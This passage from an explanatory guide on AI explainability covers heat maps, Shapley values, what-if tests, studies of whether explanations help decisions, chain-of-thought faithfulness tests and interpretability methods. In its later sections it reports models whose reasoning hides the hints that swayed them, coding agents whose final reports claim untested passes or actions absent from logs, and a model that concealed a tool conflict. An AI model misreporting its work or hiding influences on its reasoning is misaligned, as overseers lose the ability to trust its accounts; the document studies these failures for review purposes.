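Heat maps, feature contributions and what-if tests can all help show which inputs drove a prediction. Each involves changing the input and observing the output, so they work even on a model whose inner computation nobody can read. Unlike Pan's descriptions of its own code, these methods only estimate which inputs mattered, so the links they produce are inferred.

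### Heat maps from masked images

A heat map is a colored layer over an image that marks the regions that most affected a classifier's score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a way to make one by hiding random parts of the image:

1. The software draws a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell is visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. It enlarges the grid to cover the image, softens the edges and shifts the grid by a random distance. The result is a mask.
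3. It runs the classifier on the masked image and records the score for one category, such as "patrol boat".
4. It repeats this with 4,000 or 8,000 masks, depending on the classifier, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

The importance *S* of a pixel λ in image *I* is approximately:

*S*(λ) ≈ [1 / (*N* × E[*M*])] × Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) × *Mᵢ*(λ)

Here *N* is the number of masks, and *f*(*I* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) is the score for the image under mask *i*. *Mᵢ*(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ under that mask, from 0 to 1, and E[*M*] is the average visibility, here 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains more simply that, apart from the softened edges, a pixel's importance is the average score when that pixel is visible.

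An invented example with only four masks shows the arithmetic for a photograph of a ship:

| Mask | Bow | Stern | "Patrol boat" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | Visible | 0.20 |
| 2 | Visible | Hidden | 0.18 |
| 3 | Hidden | Visible | 0.08 |
| 4 | Hidden | Hidden | 0.04 |

The bow's importance is (0.20 + 0.18) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.19, and the stern's is (0.20 + 0.08) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.14. The stern's value looks high, although hiding the stern barely changes the score, because RISE averages scores without subtracting what the classifier would have given anyway. Only the differences between regions are informative, but a display that stretches its colors over the full range can make a small difference look large.

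Petsiuk and colleagues use a coarse grid because hiding individual pixels can change a classifier's score erratically and would require far more masks. As a result, the map can't show very small details. Running the classifier thousands of times for one image is also slow, and some of the maps are noisy.

To check whether a map reflects what the classifier used, Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels in order of importance and measure how quickly the classifier's score falls. Their metric is the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. On one widely used network, RISE averaged 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals. They prefer this test to asking whether the map highlights the right object, because a classifier may recognize a car partly from the road. A map that highlights the road would then explain the classifier well, even though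 relying on the road is questionable.

### The vessel scenario

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB use RISE in a fictional scenario about a submarine on a surveillance mission. Software scans the view from the submarine's mast and detects three vessels. It labels two as civilian but produces no clear label for the third. The third vessel's top two scores are 28% for "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat", which is military.

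A warning appears, and the officer opens a display with a heat map for each label. The heat map for the "military" label highlights the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon and concludes that this is a fishing boat. Because the boat is close and heading toward the submarine, the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB chose one photograph of a whaling ship to illustrate that existing methods could produce such a display. They did not test the display with officers or count how often the maps would mislead. A fair test would include vessels for which the map highlights nothing useful, and would compare officers who have the map with officers who can only zoom in.

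A heat map also shows where the model was sensitive, but not why. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB conclude that the harpoon raised the military score, which is plausible. But the officer, not the map, identified the object as a harpoon, and the map could look much the same if the network had responded to the shape of the bow or to a dark object against the sky.

A map also doesn't make clear which alternative it rules out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map highlighting a dog's fur. The fur's texture may explain why the classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but is irrelevant to the choice of "dog" over "cat". Separate maps for the military and civilian labels help, but neither shows what would change the prediction from one to the other.

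The correct label may not have been available. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB note that the classifier seems to have no category for whaling boats, and a heat map can't show that a category is missing. In the scenario, the officer noticed the problem from the low scores before any map appeared.

Evidence from medicine suggests that scores are generally a better warning of mistakes than heat maps. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two neural networks on X-rays from one US hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, another in California and two in Vietnam. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a map pointing elsewhere might indicate a mistake.

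Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence raised the detector's score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50.3%. For the same network, maps focused on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the first hospital but less likely to do so in Vietnam. A rule of thumb for recognizing a trustworthy map may therefore fail in a new setting.

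Chapagai and colleagues tested heat-map methods other than RISE and used software to evaluate the maps. A radiologist might notice something in a map that a measure of concentration does not capture.

### Feature contributions

When the input is a list of features instead of an image, software can divide the score among the features. A common method uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them to AI models under the name SHAP.

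Suppose a model estimates whether the same person committed two crimes, using the crimes' locations and the offender's behavior. In this invented case, the model gives a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with location only, 0.20 with behavior only and 0.60 with both. How much location adds depends on whether behavior is already there, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order of adding features | Location adds | Behavior adds |
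|---|---|---|
| Location, then behavior | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Behavior, then location | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Location therefore contributes 0.30 and behavior 0.20. Together with the starting score of 0.10, they add up to the final 0.60. The general formula for feature *i* among *M* features is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

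The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this share is one half for each of the two possible sets, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values divide a model's score among its features in a way that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature has more effect. These conditions make the division consistent, but an analyst may still misread it.

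The two contributions do not show how the features work together. Separately, location adds 0.20 and behavior adds 0.10, which would bring the score only to 0.40. The other 0.20 arises only when both match, and the method splits it equally between them. An analyst who sees "location: 0.30" cannot tell that a third of it depends on behavior.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. The starting score, with "neither feature", is therefore an average over those cases, and the contributions change if the developers choose a different set. Lundberg and Lee note that a common shortcut treats the features as independent. If crimes close together in place also tend to be close together in time, software that uses this shortcut can test the model on combinations that rarely occur.

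Computing time is another limit. Five features have 32 possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample. Even an exact contribution measures only a feature's influence on the score, so the location may still be poor evidence of a common offender.

### What-if tests

The simplest method is to change one input and see how the output changes. This works like replaying a run with one item removed, but for a single component. In the crime example, replacing the matching location with an average one lowers the score by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. Replacing the behavior instead lowers it by 0.30, to 0.30. The drops total 0.70, more than the score itself, because each includes the 0.20 that depends on both features together.

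These figures differ from the Shapley values but don't contradict them. A what-if test measures the effect of one change to this case, whereas a Shapley value is one feature's share of the whole score. An analyst who doubts a location needs the what-if figure, because it shows how far the score would fall if the location were wrong.

CREST, a British center for research on security threats, recommends letting analysts run such what-if tests where possible. Its example is a loan applicant who asks what would happen if their expenses were lower. CREST also warns that people are good at inventing a rationale for any set of highlighted features, especially one that fits what they already believe. A what-if test can check that rationale. Someone who thinks the harpoon explains the military score could paint it out of the photograph and run the classifier again. If the score for "patrol boat" stays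 at 20%, the explanation was wrong.

If the score falls, the harpoon is more likely to be the cause, but the painted patch may have confused the classifier in some other way. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a similar problem in their tests, where an oval piece of an image on a plain background might look like a balloon. Adding harpoons to photographs of other civilian boats would be a useful second check.

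In the two-firms case, the analyst could add the words "Firm A" to a copy of the resignation notice and rerun the ranking component. If the notice moves from ninth place into the top five, the ranking probably depends heavily on company names. The analyst would then have reason to look for other relevant records that name only one firm.

### Crime linkage at the National Crime Agency

Most research on these methods uses members of the public or students. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied working analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency, whose unit looks for series of serious sexual offenses by the same person. The analysts start from one offense and search a database of about 37,000 cases for others with similar and distinctive behavior. The search is slow and exposes them to disturbing material.

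The researchers and the agency developed a tool that ranks other offenses by the probability of a link. Five colored cells beside each probability represent similarity of behavior, distance, time between the offenses, difference in time of day and difference in victims' ages. A stronger color means the feature contributed more to the score. The tool also has a radar plot, which compares the five features across several offenses, and a behavioral matrix, which lists the recorded behaviors that occurred in each offense. The matrix contains no AI output and is much like the tables analysts used to make by hand.

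Six analysts volunteered and completed 16 sessions with real cases. Most sessions lasted 75 to 120 minutes, and each displayed the top 20 offenses for one case. An eye tracker recorded where the analysts looked, and the software logged their use of the matrix.

The analysts looked most often at the case numbers, which they needed to find the full files in other databases. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of behavior, and kept looking at these two columns even for offenses low on the list. They opened the matrix 279 times, 260 of them to compare the starting offense with a single other offense. Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts checked the AI's suggestions against traditional evidence.

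That seems right for most of the group, but habits varied widely. One analyst opened the matrix 38 times in a single session, while another opened it once in each of the last two sessions, for about 19 and 11 seconds. Six people are too few to show which habit is typical.

During the study, participants pointed out that the radar plot contained wrong data. The algorithm that calculated the plot was faulty, and the researchers discarded their results for it. Software also produces the explanation, so an explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. These analysts caught the error, but the study was not designed to measure how often analysts would catch such errors.

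The researchers ensured that at least one of the 20 offenses in every session was truly linked, but they do not report how often analysts found it. This is the most important omission because it leaves unclear whether the analysts made correct decisions. The study also had no comparison group that used the tool without the colored cells. Because the list always contained a real link, the study could not show what analysts do when the model ranks the right offense too low to appear.

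Neither eye tracking nor the analysts' ratings can fill these gaps. The analysts found the tool easy to use but had mixed views of its usefulness. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that such ratings can be misleading. Participants who judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help preferred and trusted explanations that listed the main ingredients, but they were better at spotting the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar meals.

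### Whether explanations improve decisions

Larger experiments have measured decisions directly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into two categories. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's performance varies:

| AI output with explanations, compared with | Participants | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
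|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI output alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If performance follows a bell curve, the average person given the AI's output and an explanation would do better than about 70% of people with no support, but only about 54% of people given the output alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's output.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could be due to chance. The average was 0.11 for feature contributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe changes that would alter the output. The difference between types of explanation was not significant. Haag measured only accuracy, so explanations may have other benefits, such as helping an analyst justify a decision or learn a task.

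One reason for the small effect is that many people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which students would drop out of university. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation before making their final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. The AI had agreed with their first choice, so they had little reason to read the explanation, but people are also least likely to notice a mistake when the AI has made the same one.

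Explanations can also make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI is usually right, this pattern raises average accuracy, but it does not help people reject wrong advice. The results were worse in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), where explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy.

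*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with 200 people, who judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000 with advice from an AI. The researchers had made the advice wrong half the time, and about half the participants also received SHAP explanations of it.

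Participants who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held either attitude more strongly were also more likely to abandon a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Among participants with similar attitudes, however, those who found the AI more transparent tended to make fewer such mistakes. People who feel they understand a system may therefore be better placed to catch its errors, but lose that advantage by trusting it too much.

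The experiment by Matschak and colleagues supports a possible mechanism more than it shows that SHAP made decisions worse. They randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI or how much they trusted it. The correlation between receiving explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200.

Better explanations might not solve the problem. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received entirely correct feature explanations, but only some learned to predict the AI's decisions reliably. Several of those who did still named the wrong feature when asked for the AI's rule.

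The limited evidence does not show a clear advantage for professionals, although they have more reason than paid volunteers to read explanations carefully. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested short reasons for suggested shift changes with nurses and shift planners. Participants liked the reasons, but the reasons had no significant effect on their confidence or on how often they accepted the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyzed data from expert dermatologists and found that AI advice with explanations did no better than AI advice alone. Combining independently collected human and AI judgments raised accuracy by three percentage points.

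Matschak and colleagues similarly suggest having users record their own judgment before they see the AI's explanation. In the crime-linkage tool, analysts could first see the 20 offenses in random order, without probabilities, and mark the likely links. The tool would then show its scores and the colored cells, and the analysts could focus on the offenses where their judgment differed from the tool's. This would take longer, and analysts could not use the ranking to decide which files to read first.

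## The tool's own account of its reasoning

Heat maps and feature contributions estimate from the outside which inputs changed a score. A language model can also describe its work in words, and an analyst may receive several such descriptions of one run. Suppose the tool in the two-firms case were an agent that planned its own searches:

| Text | When it appears | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
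| Plan | Before the first search | "I will compare both firms' directors, addresses and shareholders." |
| Written reasoning | Before the answer | "D is on both boards and the addresses match, so common control is likely." |
| Summary of the reasoning | Beside the answer | "Compared directors and addresses." |
| Final report | After the last step | "I checked directors, addresses and ownership." |

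In this invented run, the agent never searched for shareholders, so the final report is wrong about ownership.

A model writes each of these texts the same way it writes the answer, by predicting a likely continuation. The log contains a register search because the software ran one, whereas the words "I checked ownership" appear in the final report because they were a likely ending to a task that began with a plan to check it. In a provenance graph, the report's statements about the run would be self-reported links, unlike the recorded links that Wang and colleagues describe.

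Unlike a final report, written reasoning, also called chain of thought, comes before the answer and can affect it. But the reasoning may still misdescribe how the model reached the answer, as when a model describes the schoolbook method for an addition it did another way.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer:

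- The model has in effect settled on an answer already, and the text supplies plausible reasons for it. Researchers test for this by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write the text to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers cut or alter the reasoning and check whether performance changes as expected.
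- The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model does worse.

No single test detects all three.

### The hint test

The most common test of the first kind uses hints. For example:

1. A researcher asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions and records its answers.
2. The researcher asks the same questions again, each with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
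3. On 40 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer. The researcher sets the other 60 aside because they give no clear sign that the hint had an effect.
4. The reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, so the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%.

In the other 30 cases, the model gave the hinted answer but its reasoning cited only other grounds. Some switches may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. If four of the 40 switches would have happened without a hint, and the reasoning in those four never mentions it, then the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the remaining 36, or 28%. A researcher can estimate the number of chance switches by asking the questions twice without hints.

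Anthropic used this test in a 2025 study of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning. Another paper by Young gives 25% as the rate for only some types of hint, so the figure may not be an overall average.

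Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and a fixed wrong answer for each. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint:

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
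| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

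These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models improved. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The faithfulness rate depends heavily on how faithfulness is defined. Young also used a second method, which first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. An analyst should therefore ask how a developer measured a published faithfulness rate before relying on it.

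Because the rate for earlier answers is low, an analyst who includes a tool's previous answer when asking it to recheck a conclusion may get the same answer back, with reasons that look independent.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes similar tests. In one set of health questions, an added cue shifted the model's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like a rationale independent of the cue. The final answers mentioned the cue more often than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

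Developers are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less of it in more powerful models.

### What the analyst actually sees

Even when the reasoning mentions an influence, the answer may not. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models gave the hinted answer:

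| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. A word search is crude. It counted "source" as a sign of the answer-key hint, for example, although the word has many other uses, and it missed paraphrases. But such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. An analyst who can read only the answer would miss most of what the reasoning reveals about these hints.

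Many analysts can't read the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns it. The developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but most recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which an agency can store but can't read.

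Anthropic states that the summaries preserve the key ideas, but users have no original to compare them with, and a summary could omit the one sentence that mentions a hint. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several Claude models may refuse. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the raw text, and Young's results come from such models.

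### Why written reasoning is still useful

The main argument for reading the account anyway is that a model may have to write out its intermediate results to solve a difficult task. It can do only so much computation before it produces the next piece of text. If a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Suppose D owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of Firm B, which gives D an indirect stake of 30%. A model may be able to work that out at once. With ten layers of companies and several shareholders in each, it may have to write out the percentages along the way, and an analyst can then check them.

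Some evidence supports this argument. Young describes earlier experiments in which Anthropic researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks, as one would expect if models need the text for only some tasks. OpenAI had a second model read only the reasoning and judge what the first model had done, such as whether a cue had influenced it. These judgments were generally more accurate when the reasoning was longer.

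But more tasks are becoming easy enough for models to do without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do far more this way than earlier models could, and cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, and sometimes almost none, which explains most of its lower score when the second model read only the reasoning. A current model can probably work out whether two firms share a director without writing anything out.

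The argument also covers only the steps that the model had to write down. A model might correctly calculate D's stake through ten layers of companies and never mention that it chose D as the person to investigate because of a remark in the analyst's question.

Another reason to read a model's explanation is that it may help predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

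gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

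However, 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues used short, structured cases and had models make the predictions, so explanations may help an analyst less in a complicated investigation. An analyst can still treat an explanation as a prediction and test it, for example by changing the shared address it gives as the reason and seeing whether the tool's answer changes.

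### Plans and final reports

An agent's plan and final report are easier to check than its reasoning, because they mostly concern actions that the software logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared all three records in 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. Not every session had a plan, a report and a log, so the number of sessions differs by measure:

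| Measure | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of logged actions that the report refers to | 5,115 | 9.4% |
| Average accuracy of a log reconstructed from the report alone, from 0 to 1 | 5,289 | 0.20 |
| Average share of planned steps that the agent abandoned | 2,646 | 27.7% |
| Reports that resemble the plan more than the log | 2,327 | 38.7% |

The first two results sound worse than they are, because they mainly show that the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%, even if one claim covers several actions, such as "I updated all 12 files". A reconstruction that correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores only 0.13. Neither result shows whether the reports leave out what matters.

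The comparison with the plan is more informative. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its report implies all three steps, the whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first, which gives 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

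The median across all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). The two-firms agent made this mistake when it reported the ownership check it had planned. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six kinds, such as reading and writing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that they can't tell from their data why reports come to resemble the plan.

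They also tried to measure false claims. They used a language model to check the claims that simple rules could not match to the log, and the combined method classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. But when the researchers checked 99 of the model's classifications by hand, they found support for only 36 claims, while the model had classified 66 as supported. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The 99 claims were a selection of the harder cases, so they do not give a reliable overall rate either.

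One report read "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action.

OpenAI's tests suggest that newer models make fewer false reports. In coding tasks chosen to provoke such reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. These ratios do not show how often either model would give an analyst a false report in ordinary use.

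### Checking the account against the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the log and the report together. They also distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes. A reviewer can check "I searched the register" by finding the search. To check "D is still a director", the reviewer has to find the step that established it, which may not exist.

For the agent in the two-firms case, the checks might look like this:

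| Statement in the final report | What the reviewer looks for | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched the register for both firms." | A register search with both names in its arguments | The search, with 12 results |
| "I checked ownership." | A search for shareholders, or a record that lists them | Neither |
| "D is still a director of Firm B." | A search for resignations, or a current list of directors | Neither, but the resignation notice is ninth in the list of results |
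| "I used no other sources." | Calls to any other tool | None, which settles the matter only if the software logs every tool |
| "The shared address was the main reason." | Nothing in the log can confirm this | The model received both address filings |

The reviewer can settle the first three statements in a few minutes, but the last one requires repeated replays with and without the two address filings.

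## Examining the computation inside the model

Replays can show that the two address filings changed the answer in the two-firms case, but not how the model used them. An ordinary log does not record the calculations the model performs between receiving the input text and producing the output text.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through many layers. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, a step called attention, and then changes the numbers at each position. The output of the last layer determines how likely each possible next token is. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations, and they are the closest thing a language model has to internal steps.

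Software can store activations, but they have no labels such as "D is on both boards". A model with 36 layers and 4,000 numbers per list would produce about 430 million activations while reading 3,000 tokens. Researchers need a way to turn these numbers into something a person can read, and then a way to check the result.

### Tracing influence through the model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the units inside a model that influenced one particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method has four steps:

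1. Researchers train a stand-in that imitates part of each layer with a large set of units called features. The training discourages the stand-in from using many features at once, so only a few are active at any point.
2. They label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature that responds to Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".
3. They run one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and remove the weakest links.
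4. They change a feature while the original model is running and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the last step with one of the 2025 experiments. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph led from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to Austin. When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is also an ablation, but of an intermediate result instead of a record, and a wrong graph could have failed it.

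In the addition example, from the same research, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. According to the graph, one path estimated the sum at roughly 92, while a parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation justifies the answer but poorly describes how the model computed it. The model probably learned the explanation from people's written accounts of addition and the calculation from practice at predicting sums.

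Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured a small part of what the model did. The main gaps are:

- **Attention.** The method takes the model's attention patterns as given. A graph can trace information from record 3 to the answer, but can't explain why the model drew on that record.
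- **Errors.** Whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained contribution.
- **Inactive features.** A graph contains only features that were active. It would not help an analyst who wants to know why the model never considered Firm B's shareholders.

Šekrst and Geld add the more basic objection that the graph primarily explains the stand-in. Two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside. The Dallas experiment reduces this problem because the original model answered "Sacramento", but the Texas feature the researchers suppressed belonged to the stand-in.

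### Describing activations in words

Reading a graph takes training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method whose output anyone can read. They trained two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so nobody has to supply a correct description. The usual measure of success is:

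score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The Claude versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score highly and still be false. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a witness who mentions "the director who lives on Mill Street" may lead the police to the right person even if that person moved away last year. The score also doesn't require readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to start the training with summaries written by another Claude model, and some early runs without this step degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising.

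The descriptions also made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more often right than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. An analyst can check claims about the input against the log, but has no comparable record for checking claims about what the model inferred.

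Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a hint that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but they do not accept that the experiment shows the state is a belief about rewards, since it might equally be a representation of the instructions.

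In one case from the same paper that is close to an analyst's work, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. In an attribution graph, an "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output, which supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

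Other researchers train a model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* introduced a dataset for this training, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the resulting "activation oracles" learn from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained. A reviewer can ask an oracle directly about a suspicion, but the question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. An oracle asked about a request to bypass electronic locks replied with an invented story about memorable brand names.

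*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the input text from an activation and a second to answer questions using only that reconstruction, which a person can inspect. On short texts, using activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 0.62 out of 1 for recovering the gist and details, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. But an analyst with a good log already has the input text, so the score mainly measures how well the method reads activations, not whether it reveals the model's reasoning.

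### Whether the descriptions help an investigation

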